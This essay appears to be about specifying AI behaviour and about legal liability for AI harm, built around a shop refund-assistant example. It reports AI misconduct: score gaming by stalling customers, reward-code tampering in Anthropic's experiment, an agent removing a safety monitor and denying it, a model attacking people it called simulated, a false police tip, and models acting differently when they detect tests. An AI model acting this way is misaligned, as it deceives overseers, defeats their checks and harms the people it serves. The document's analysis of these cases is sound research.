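A tester can check this in an afternoon by giving the assistant a few hundred invented cases and counting the mismatches. But suppose a customer writes on day 40 that her kettle gives her an electric shock whenever she touches it. Under the table, the assistant should decline, so an assistant that declines is working as specified and the fault is in the table. The shop can add a row for dangerous goods, but it will need another when a problem comes up that the new row doesn't cover. The table describes the assistant's effect function, and whoever writes the rows has to keep the purpose in mind.

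The shop could instead give the assistant an objective: "Resolve as many cases as possible without a second complaint, at the lowest cost. Never refuse a refund that our policy grants, never say anything false, and pass refunds above £200 to staff." This objective covers the kettle case, because a customer with a dangerous kettle and no refund is sure to complain again.

Now suppose the shop gives the assistant one point for each case resolved, meaning the customer doesn't write again, and takes off one point for each £100 refunded. A hundred customers have valid claims for £40 each. If the assistant pays them all at once, it spends £4,000 and 95 of them don't write again, so it scores 95 − 40 = 55. It could instead ask each customer for a photo, a second photo from another angle, and then the serial number. If 40 customers give up, it spends only £2,400, and those 40 cases count as resolved.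 If 55 of the other 60 customers don't write again after being paid, the score is 95 − 24 = 71. The assistant has refused nobody and said nothing false. A limit on photo requests would prevent this, but the assistant could still put customers off with slow replies or a confusing form.

A specification by values might read: "Treat customers as an honest and considerate shop worker would. Be fair to the shop too, and use your judgment where the policy is silent." An assistant that follows this will refund the kettle and won't wear people down with requests for photos. But suppose two customers ask to return identical pans after eight months of use. The assistant refunds the one who writes three moving paragraphs about losing his job and refuses the one who writes two lines. A considerate worker might have made either decision, so a tester can't mark either as an error, but together they are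 unfair. If the first customer posts his message online, other people can copy it to try to get refunds.

A sensible shop would combine these, with a table for routine cases, limits on spending, and values for all other cases. It would also have to say which takes priority when they conflict.

We can't infer what kind of thing the assistant is from the form of its specification. A human clerk with plenty of goals can work from a specification written as a table. An engineer who thinks of the assistant purely as an artifact can still require it to be considerate, and test for that by having a panel of customers rate its replies.

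### Many networks fit the same data

The shop can put any of these texts in the assistant's instructions, but nobody can write them directly into the weights. A developer has to turn them into examples and rewards, and training then finds a network that does well on those. Usually many other networks would have done equally well.

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, described this problem in a 2020 paper, "Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning". A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data of the familiar kind but behave differently elsewhere. One of their illustrations is an epidemic. In a standard model, the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

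dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others, S/N is the share of the population that can still catch the disease, and D is how many days people stay infectious on average. At the start nearly everyone can catch it, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. If β is 0.2 and D is 10, that rate is 0.1 a day. If β is 0.3 and D is 5, it is also 0.1 a day. Early case counts therefore can't distinguish the two, but about 15% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and only about 6% at the peak of the second.

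The same thing happens with neural networks, which have far more adjustable numbers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied more than ten times as much on pixelated ones. Networks trained to detect eye disease likewise agreed closely on scans from camera types in the training data, but less closely on scans from a type that was missing from it.

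Suppose the shop's customers with valid claims usually write long messages because they have something to describe. The training examples then fit "refund valid claims" and "refund long messages" about equally well, which is the kind of ambiguity that led to goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. The document on the manager's desk specifies which rule the shop meant, but it was never used in training.

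D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing for the requirements that ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. The shop could write short valid claims and long invalid ones, and reject any version of the assistant that gets them wrong. This works only for differences that someone thinks to test, so "we trained it to refund valid claims" describes the developer's aim and is only weak evidence of what the network learned.

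### Whether a reward becomes the goal

A reward looks more like an objective than a set of examples does, because it scores how well the system did. Alexander Turner's 2022 essay "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target" argues against inferring from this that the system's goal is a high score.

A small calculation shows the basis of the argument. Suppose that the refund assistant offers customers with valid claims a voucher with probability p and otherwise pays a refund. The probability depends on a single weight θ by the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). After the assistant offers a voucher and receives a reward R, a simple training rule changes the weight by

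η × R × (1 − p)

where η is the step size. With θ at 0, the assistant offers vouchers half the time. If η and R are both 1 and it happens to offer one, θ rises to 0.5 and p to about 62%. The reward appears in the rule as a multiplier, and the network never has to represent it. If the assistant had paid a refund that time and earned nothing, θ would have stayed at 0, even if a voucher would have earned a million points.

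Turner therefore describes reward as chiseling habits of thought into a network. This leaves open what the network comes to aim at, if anything. The assistant might end up valuing accepted vouchers or happy customers, or it might just have a habit of mentioning vouchers. Turner's view weakens the old worry that any system trained by reward will try to seize control of the reward counter, and equally the hope that rewarding good conduct is enough to produce good aims.

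The best reply is an argument that Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made in another 2022 essay. Human raters will make mistakes, she argued, and whenever they do, a network that does what it predicts they will approve of will score higher than one that tries to do what they actually want. Over enough different tasks, training should then favour networks that aim at the score. Turner can answer that training only reinforces what a network does, and that simpler habits may earn most of the reward before this aim develops. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about raters and rewards before it receives any reward, so it can easily draw on the idea of aiming at the score.

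Turner's argument also doesn't apply to every design. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board and Atari games, predicts future rewards and searches for moves that lead to high ones. It optimises predicted reward because its designers built the search to do that.

In "Sycophancy to Subterfuge" (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested something close to the old worry that reward itself will become a model's target. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, in ways ranging from flattering the user to altering a checklist. Then they gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, though nobody had trained it to do that. A model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 trials. So reward can become a target, or at least tampering with checks can become a habit, but in this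 experiment the model edited its reward code only about once in 700 trials.

Changing the situation would be more useful to the shop than studying the scoring formula. The shop could tell the assistant that nobody will score certain conversations. If the assistant stops pushing vouchers only in those conversations, it was probably aiming for a high score. If it keeps pushing them, it either has a habit the shop needs to correct or actually prefers vouchers.

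### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) called the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". A central section, the chain of command, ranked instructions by priority. OpenAI's fixed rules came first, then its adjustable rules, the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, the user's instructions, and finally some default guidelines. In the shop example, the shop is the developer and the customer is the user, so a customer couldn't remove the 30-day limit by telling the assistant to ignore it. It's less clear what the assistant should do about the kettle. The shop's instruction to decline outranks the customer's request, but the model was also supposed to disregard instructions it suspected were mistaken, and the shop presumably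 didn't mean to leave people with live kettles.

The same document called the assistant a tool but listed "misaligned goals" among the risks. In one example, an assistant asked to clean up a desktop deletes all the files. The document listed "execution errors" separately, such as understanding a medical question but giving the wrong dose. OpenAI thus described some failures as those of an agent and others as those of an artifact.

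On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as being faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. The company wants models to use good judgment "in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address", according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

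The values in OpenAI's new Model Spec are still rules of action, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) comparison of the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, so the change is smaller than a move from rules to character. The new version also cut back passages about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity. OpenAI treated these as matters of style, while Mowshowitz thinks it should have promoted them. OpenAI also doesn't want its models to have large aims of their own. Earlier in the year, it wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that benefiting humanity was not a goal for the models to pursue autonomously. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the new Spec warns against following instructions too literally, but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that the user could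 regret it, but the user decides whether to send it.

The document's list of risks also replaces "misaligned goals" and "execution errors" with a single heading for failures that originate with GPT, as it now calls the model. Mowshowitz would have kept the two separate. A single heading is easier to apply because people can record a failure, such as the loss of files, without first working out why it happened. But anyone trying to prevent a repeat will need to know whether the cause was a misaligned goal or an execution error.

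Under one new rule, GPT should "treat the side effects of its actions as real" unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. This applies directly to the kind of argument Mythos 5 made, that the people it was attacking were simulated. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, not only side effects. Still, the rule is well chosen because it applies whether or not the model thinks it is in a test, so testers can check compliance without deciding whether the model sincerely believes its own arguments.

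### Anthropic's constitution and Microsoft's draft

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, described it as a move away from training the model to follow a simple list. The constitution has a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping to make biological weapons, but it mostly explains what Anthropic hopes Claude will value and why. *Claude’s Constitution* is addressed mainly to Claude and uses words "normally reserved for humans", including "virtue" and "wisdom".

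Anthropic's stated reason for those words is partly about engineering. Claude learned from human text, so the company expects it to reason with human concepts by default. The constitution also says Claude could draw broad lessons from narrow rules. If developers trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the person, it might learn that it is the kind of thing that cares more about protecting itself than about helping. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code experiment, in which narrow training led to malicious answers on unrelated subjects, makes this more plausible. Someone who doubts that Claude has any virtues could still write the constitution this way if it works.

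Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, rejects the idea of AI as a peer and opens with the premise that "people matter more than AI" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Microsoft AI's earlier essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, said the company did not want "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy" and preferred systems directed at particular problems. Both documents come close to treating AI as a designed artifact, since they define it by the human purposes it serves.

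The rules themselves are harder to fit to an ordinary tool. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. An ordinary tool does neither, so it needs no such rules. MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) quotes Microsoft calling containing, controlling and aligning such systems "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced". An engineer could restate the shutdown rule as a requirement on a machine, such as "stops within one second of the stop command in every tested state". But to choose which states to test, the engineer would have to consider when a system might have a reason not to stop.

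The three documents differ less on what a model should do than on why. Suppose the shop's payment system rejects a refund, and the assistant notices an administrator's password in a file it can read. Microsoft's draft says a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (2026). OpenAI's forbids getting around restrictions by indirect means. Anthropic's tells Claude to be wary of reasoning toward whatever conclusion would let it finish the task, and of concluding that a situation isn't real. It also says it is fine to report that a task can't be done. An assistant that followed any of these documents would leave the password alone and tell the shop about the problem.

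Mythos 5 did almost exactly what Anthropic's document warns against, whatever part the document had in its training. OpenAI's models also fall short of its Spec. A week before the October update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI has also measured its models' compliance, using prompts that cover every part of the Spec that applies to text conversations. The later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. They probably do better in everyday conversation, because the prompts were written to probe the Spec. But the test left out agents that use tools, and the serious incidents of 2026 involved agents. Microsoft's compliance can't be measured yet, because its draft code is meant to guide models from 2027 onwards (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code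 of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

### Training on reasons and training on cases

If a specification by values has an advantage, it should appear in situations the specification doesn't describe. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this advantage in "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026). They tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which the model may misbehave. Training a model on cases much like the test improved its score on the test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well also helped.

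This suggests that training the shop's assistant on a thousand sample conversations in which it asks for one photo and then pays might teach it only to ask for one photo. It might learn more from explaining to new staff why wearing down a customer with a valid claim amounts to refusing the claim. That explanation also covers slow replies and confusing forms, which don't appear in the sample conversations.

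Rules can carry over too, if the model learns to reason about them. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained two OpenAI models to consult a short policy against deceptive and covert actions before they acted. Across 26 kinds of test, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some of the improvement may not be real, because the trained models recognised more often that they were being tested, and behaved better when they did. The policy was a set of rules rather than a description of good character. Together with the results on Claude, this suggests that giving the model the content of a specification during training, rather than only examples of the right behaviour, matters more than whether the specification lists rules or virtues.

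Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less optimistic in "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some methods carry over much better than others and whose most striking figure comes from one test. But it is a reason not to assume that a model trained on a description of good character has that character everywhere. In the replays of Mythos 5's attack, the model gave good answers about whether the attack would do harm and then attacked, which fits Lindsey's account well.

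Both descriptions are consistent with all of this. On the agent description, a model that learns reasons has acquired values, which it applies to new cases as a person would, and Lindsey's narrow contexts are where those values are weak or absent. On the artifact description, explanations are richer training data. They rule out more of the networks that would have fitted the examples, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun, and the narrow contexts are the ones the data failed to cover. Neither description predicted how far advice about other people's dilemmas would carry over.

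A more informative case would be one where the usual behaviour conflicts with the reason for it. Suppose the shop has trained its assistant to ask for only one photo and has explained that repeated requests wear down people with valid claims. A customer who already has her refund asks which photos she will need for a claim against the courier. The reason for the limit doesn't apply, because more photos will help her. If the assistant still suggests only one, the explanation has only strengthened the habit, but if it suggests several, it has learned something from the explanation that the sample conversations could not have taught it.

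## Who answers for the harm

Even when a specification makes clear that a model did wrong, someone has to deal with the consequences. Suppose the shop's refund assistant tells the customer whose kettle gives her shocks that a slight tingle is normal. She keeps using the kettle, and the next shock puts her in hospital. She can sue the manufacturer, but she would have unplugged the kettle if the assistant hadn't reassured her. Nobody at the shop wrote that advice, and the company that developed the model knew nothing about the kettle.

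Answering for harm can mean taking the blame for it or paying for it, and the two often fall on different people. An employer who has done nothing wrong may have to pay for an accident that a careless employee caused. Many arguments about responsibility for AI are convincing about blame but much weaker about payment.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes the best-known argument that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. It starts with ordinary objects. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Users learn what to expect from instructions, whether written or just understood, and this passes control from the maker to them. Sometimes neither has control. Suppose a NASA technician is steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, and radio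 signals take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss.

Matthias thinks learning machines will make such cases common. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The makers and operators of learning machines cannot predict or control everything these machines do.
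3. The machines themselves cannot be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. It also could not have removed all such errors beforehand, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias adds that nobody can read what a neural network has learned, and that a software agent may do things its maker doesn't find out about until much later. Anthropic, for example, took 72 days to discover the Philadelphia tip.

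Blame plausibly requires control and foresight. But Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and the law often makes people pay for harm they could not have prevented. A dairy that sells contaminated milk may have to pay even if its inspections were as good as anyone's, because it profits from the sales, can spread the cost over all its customers, and is in the best position to look for a safer method. A defender of Matthias could answer that compensation doesn't settle whether anyone did wrong, which may be what a grieving family most wants to know. That still leaves a much smaller responsibility gap, since victims can receive compensation even when no one is to blame.

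Makers also have more control than Matthias allows. The lift manufacturer can predict that a lift designed to minimise the average wait will sometimes leave one person waiting for a very long time, even if it can't predict which executive will miss a meeting. It could add a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because it can't rule out errors, but concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. His argument also relies on machines that keep learning after they are sold. A typical language model's weights don't change while people use it, so its developer can test the same weights that customers will get, although long conversations and stored notes bring back some of the unpredictability.

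Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that the responsibility gap appears only if we describe AI systems without including human goals. On this view, any sub-goals an AI system sets itself serve goals that people built into it. To assign responsibility, Popa asks what the machine was meant to achieve and which other norms it should not have broken. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop around a flat to save its battery and injures a child. The dog's purpose was to entertain the child, and toys should also be safe, so the designers should have tested it for collisions. Institutions that approved the robot may share the responsibility.

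This explains what the robot should have done, but not whether anyone could have prevented the accident. A surgeon's goal is to keep the patient alive, and a patient can die without the surgeon making a mistake. Popa's claim also fits an AI system's deployment function better than its goals. If the CoinRun program had the goal of reaching the right-hand end of the level, nobody gave it that goal. Popa could reply that ignoring the coin counts as a failure only because people wanted the program to get it. That is right, and it is a reason to question those people first.

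Matthias gives no separate argument that machines can't be responsible, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow does in "Killer Robots" (2007). He argues that punishing a machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Companies are a counterexample. They can't suffer either, but courts fine them, and the threat of a fine affects what they do. This shows that something without feelings can pay, though not that it deserves blame. Fines work on companies only because companies own money. A language model owns nothing, so at present a fine on a model would fall on its developer.

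### Defective products

Product liability is the area of law that deals most directly with harm from artifacts. Liability doesn't depend on what the product was trying to do, or often even on whether the manufacturer was careless. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law, distinguishes three kinds of defect.

| Defect | Test | In a kettle | In a language model |
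|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The item departs from its intended design, however careful the manufacturer was | One kettle has a loose wire | One copy of the weights is corrupt |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it | No kettle of this type has an earth wire | Every copy reassures people about electric shocks |
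| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them | The leaflet doesn't say to keep the base dry | The developer doesn't tell shops that the model's safety advice is unreliable |

A court is more likely to compare the refund assistant with other copies of the same model than with anything its developer has published about how the model should behave. If all the copies give the same bad advice, the fault is in the design. But if the developer has published a document saying that the model should care about people's safety, the customer's lawyer could call this document the intended design and the bad advice a manufacturing defect, which the developer is liable for however careful it was. If courts accepted that argument, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to pay whenever a model caused harm by breaking Anthropic's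 constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. Since nobody can yet train a model that always follows such a document, companies would have a strong reason to publish vaguer ones.

### A better design for trained weights

In many American states, someone who claims a design defect has to propose a reasonable alternative design. Florida's Supreme Court, however, held in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) that a product can be defective because it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, and that the victim does not have to prove that a better design existed.

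Nobody can write down the weights the assistant should have had in the way an engineer can draw the earth wire missing from the kettle. The customer can instead propose a change at another stage of production. The shop could have added a filter that passes messages about shocks, fire or gas to its staff, or chosen another model that gave safer advice at a similar price. The developer could have trained the model on examples in which the assistant tells people to unplug a dangerous appliance.

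The filter is the easiest of these to defend in court, because an expert can build one and test it in a few days. Retraining is much harder to demonstrate, because the developer has the data and the computers, and another training run may change thousands of unrelated answers. The retrained model might give safe advice about kettles but refuse to discuss toasters. The court would then have to weigh the injuries avoided against the loss of useful answers, as it would for a car that is safer but slower.

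The customer also has to show that the better design would have prevented her injury. Because the model chooses its words partly at random, an expert can only compare how often each version gives the dangerous advice. Suppose that in 1,000 replays of her conversation, the original model gives it 300 times and the retrained model 60 times. Retraining then prevents 80% of the dangerous answers, so it would probably have prevented hers. If the retrained model gives the advice 200 times, retraining prevents only a third. If a court requires each victim to show that retraining would more likely than not have prevented her injury, it would then have to reject every claim, even though retraining would have spared one victim in three. American courts have faced the same difficulty with drugs and chemicals, and some require evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk.

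This test works the same way whether the weights contain a bad habit or a wrong goal. If the assistant reassures customers in order to avoid refunds, the alternative design is a training process that doesn't produce that goal, and the expert can run the same comparison. But the difference affects which alternative would work. A filter for the word "shock" may fix a bad habit, but an assistant that is trying to avoid refunds may find another way to put the customer off.

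### The Character.AI case

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025). At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order did not establish what caused Setzer's death.

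The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment protected its output as speech. The court held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. Garcia objected to what the characters said about sex and suicide. She also alleged design defects: the app did not check users' ages, lacked reporting mechanisms, gave its characters human mannerisms, and did not let users exclude indecent content. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects. It was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech.

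The distinction between design and expression is clear for an age check, which engineers can add without changing anything the chatbot says. It is less clear for habits learned in training, because these appear only in the output. A character that says "uhm" is producing words, but the court listed such mannerisms among the design choices. By that reasoning, a trained tendency to flatter users or discourage them from seeing friends could also be a design defect. A company would probably reply that calling the tendency a design defect still makes it liable for what the chatbot says.

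In a footnote to the order, the court says that a chatbot is not a "person" and so the Bill of Rights does not protect it. The court based the defendants' duty of care on their release of the app, which created a foreseeable risk that they could control. This directly answers Matthias, because control over that risk was enough to create the duty, even without control over each reply. The court also found that Garcia had alleged enough for Google to be liable as the maker of a component. She claimed that the underlying model originated at Google and that Google substantially helped to integrate its technology into the app. The developer of the refund assistant's model could face a similar claim.

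Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the parties settled, so no jury decided the case. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early successes of this kind might give plaintiffs false hope, but plaintiffs have kept suing. In *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, Stan (2026) counted more than 20 pending lawsuits against OpenAI alone by June 2026, including one in which Florida calls ChatGPT a dangerous product.

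Winning such a case may not be enough to get paid. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes court papers in which the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company owed more than $50 million, and Disney opened the bidding for its assets at $20 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A family with an unpaid claim could therefore recover more from Google, even if its case against Google is weaker than its case against the company that ran the app.

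### The European directive

European law avoids much of the argument in the Florida case because *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product. The directive applies to products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

Under the new directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The victim doesn't have to propose an alternative design. Courts must consider, among other things, how people can be expected to use the product, the needs of its intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A better version does not by itself prove that an earlier one was defective.

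Suppose a company sells Matthias's robot dog in the EU under these rules, and the dog learns to gallop only after a family has taken it home. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. But it cannot use this defence if the defect is due to software within its control, or to the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can send updates still has control. The maker of the robot dog therefore couldn't avoid paying for the child's injury by showing that the dog learned to gallop in the family's flat.

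The executive who missed a meeting because of the lift would get nothing under the directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless it is used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work at all. National law may still allow other claims.

Another defence could bring back the responsibility gap for defects that are hard to discover. Unless a member state has removed it, manufacturers can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was within their control. Nobody can read most of what a neural network has learned, but testers can discover a defect without being able to explain it. A tester who asks the refund assistant about electric shocks will discover its dangerous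 advice. The defence is more plausible for a fault that appears only after hundreds of steps in an unusual task.

The directive also makes cases easier to prove. Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the link as long as the claimant shows that it is likely. The court must also presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when required, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The company can try to rebut these presumptions, but it would then have to pay for the experiments on its model.

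Responsibility can also move along the supply chain. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as its manufacturer. This might include a shop that retrains a model for its own use. A component maker can escape liability by proving that the fault came from the finished product's design or from instructions it received. If the shop had asked the developer for a model that talks customers out of returning things, the developer could use that defence.

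### Answering for an agent

Treating something as an agent doesn't mean it has to pay for the harm it causes. If the airport detection dog knocks over a traveller while chasing its tennis ball, the dog's goal of getting the ball explains what it did, but the traveller will claim against the customs service. The same is true of many human agents. If a clerk had carelessly told the customer that a tingle from a kettle was normal, the shop would usually have to pay for her injury, even if it had chosen and trained him well.

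It would be odd if the shop could avoid this by replacing the clerk with a language model. In "The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin compare AI programs to agents that have no intentions but create risks for other people. They argue that the law should therefore hold the people who design and use these programs to objective standards such as reasonable care, and that a company should not owe less care because it uses a program in place of a person. A court can then ask whether the advice about the kettle was reasonable, without asking what the model meant by it.

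In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) also want humans to answer for AI systems, but they think it is a mistake to rule out intentions. In law, intent has never depended only on what someone was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. Courts also convict companies of crimes, though companies have no minds. So Gervais and Nay propose that courts treat an AI system's act as intentional where a particular legal rule requires intent, and then attribute the act to the people or company behind the system.

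The difference matters for wrongs such as fraud, which usually require a deliberate or reckless falsehood. Suppose the refund assistant tells a customer that her 30 days have run out when its records show that she has a week left. If replays show that it gives the wrong date only when that saves the shop money, Gervais and Nay's approach allows a court to call the falsehood intentional and hold the shop liable, even if no human had thought of the fraud. That seems fair if the shop only has to return the money, but harsh if its owner faces prison. In criminal cases, it is safer to ask whether the owner was reckless in using the assistant.

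Under agency law, companies could be least liable for the worst kind of misalignment. Employers generally pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if they do the work in a forbidden way. If a van driver crashes while speeding to finish his deliveries, his employer usually has to pay. But the employer usually isn't liable if the driver uses the van to rob a bank, because he is pursuing a purpose of his own. The incidents that Anthropic calls "persistence" resemble speeding. If a model abandoned its task for an unrelated goal, however, a company could argue that the model was no longer working for it. Product liability avoids this problem because a model that abandons its task to pursue a dangerous goal is less safe than anyone is entitled to expect.

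### Companies run by AI

Courts can apply these rules only if they know whose product or agent caused the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone in 2030 who lets Claude speed up a home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The agents that probed routers no longer exist, and nobody recognises the copy of Claude that approved the arrangement.

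Arbel and colleagues want the law to link every AI action to a human. They don't think this will be enough, because AI systems will make many decisions that no human reviews. So they also want the law to give the systems themselves a reason to behave, which requires identifying stable groups of AIs with coherent goals.

The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it can own property, make contracts and be sued, but AIs run it. Its owners must be identifiable humans. They give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which can grant limited permissions to other AIs. An action counts as the A-corp's only if it carries the certificate. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, so the manager has a reason to avoid lawsuits and to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that manage this badly will run out of money.

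We don't know whether today's models would respond to such incentives. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, models did not write better essays when the prize would fund an outcome they preferred, so the threat of losing money for such an outcome might not influence them either. But models do work towards goals in their prompts. A model managing a business might avoid lawsuits simply because its prompt tells it to keep the business solvent.

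Limited assets are a more familiar problem. Suppose an A-corp owns $100,000 and has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm, which a $5,000 precaution would prevent. The expected harm is $100,000, so society is better off if the A-corp takes the precaution. But the A-corp can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $1,000, and it saves money by doing nothing. Compulsory insurance and liability for the owners would both help. Arbel and colleagues say owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

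The main objection to giving AI systems legal personhood is that it would hide human responsibility. A developer could put a risky model into an A-corp, take out the profits, and leave victims to sue an entity with no assets. Gervais and Nay reject personhood for AI systems and argue that attributing their acts to humans serves the same practical purpose.

Defenders of A-corps can reply that an A-corp's owners must be identifiable, unlike the owners of many AI agents today, and that people already hide behind ordinary companies. Garcia alleged that Character Technologies' founders had set it up to get around Google's safety rules, and had left a shell behind when they returned to Google. The court gave her time to gather evidence on whether it had jurisdiction over the founders personally. The problem isn't peculiar to AI, then, but an A-corp could still add one more layer between victims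 and the people who profited. It would be safest for the A-corp to pay first and for its owners and developers to remain liable for the rest.

### The police tip in court

The false tip in Philadelphia did little damage because it went to spam. Suppose a detective had instead spent a week on it and repeatedly questioned an innocent man, who developed an anxiety disorder as a result.

American product liability would not suit his case well, because its strict rules apply to companies that sell or distribute products, and Anthropic was using the test rig itself. He would probably have to sue for negligence, but he could use much of the same evidence. He could easily describe a better design, in which the rig used saved copies of web pages or blocked all form submissions.

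He would have a stronger case if this happened in the EU under the new directive. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and the directive covers medically recognised psychological harm. He would still have to show that the tip caused his illness, and Anthropic might argue that the detective's decisions did. The directive does not reduce a company's liability when someone else also contributed to the damage. The police department could not claim for the wasted week, since only natural persons have a right to compensation.

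Agency law starts from what Claude did. If Anthropic had hired a student to perform example tasks on random web pages, and the student had told the police he remembered seeing someone near a murder scene, he would have been careless at best. Anthropic would probably have to answer for it, because he was doing his job, however badly. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the company owes the same care when it gives the job to Claude. The innocent man wouldn't need to show that Claude meant to deceive anyone or that the rig lacked a particular safeguard.

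Intent would matter in a criminal case. In Pennsylvania, it is an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime when you know you have none. A student who invented a sighting would fit that description. Claude had seen nothing, but nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip, so an ordinary prosecution of the company would be difficult. Gervais and Nay's approach would let a court ask whether to treat the tip as knowingly false. Anthropic's explanation that Claude was only producing example content would then be a defence, much as an actor isn't lying to the police when he reports a murder in a film. If the court rejected that defence, Anthropic would have to pay any fine, because Claude has no money and no legal existence of its own.

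## Engineering for safety under each description

A court looks at the false police tip after it has happened, but engineers have to decide beforehand how much testing is enough and which safeguards would prevent another. They have good methods for both, but developed them for brakes, valves and aircraft, which don't try to achieve anything. The calculations in those methods depend on how failures arise, and a system with goals may fail in ways they leave out.

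### What a clean test record proves

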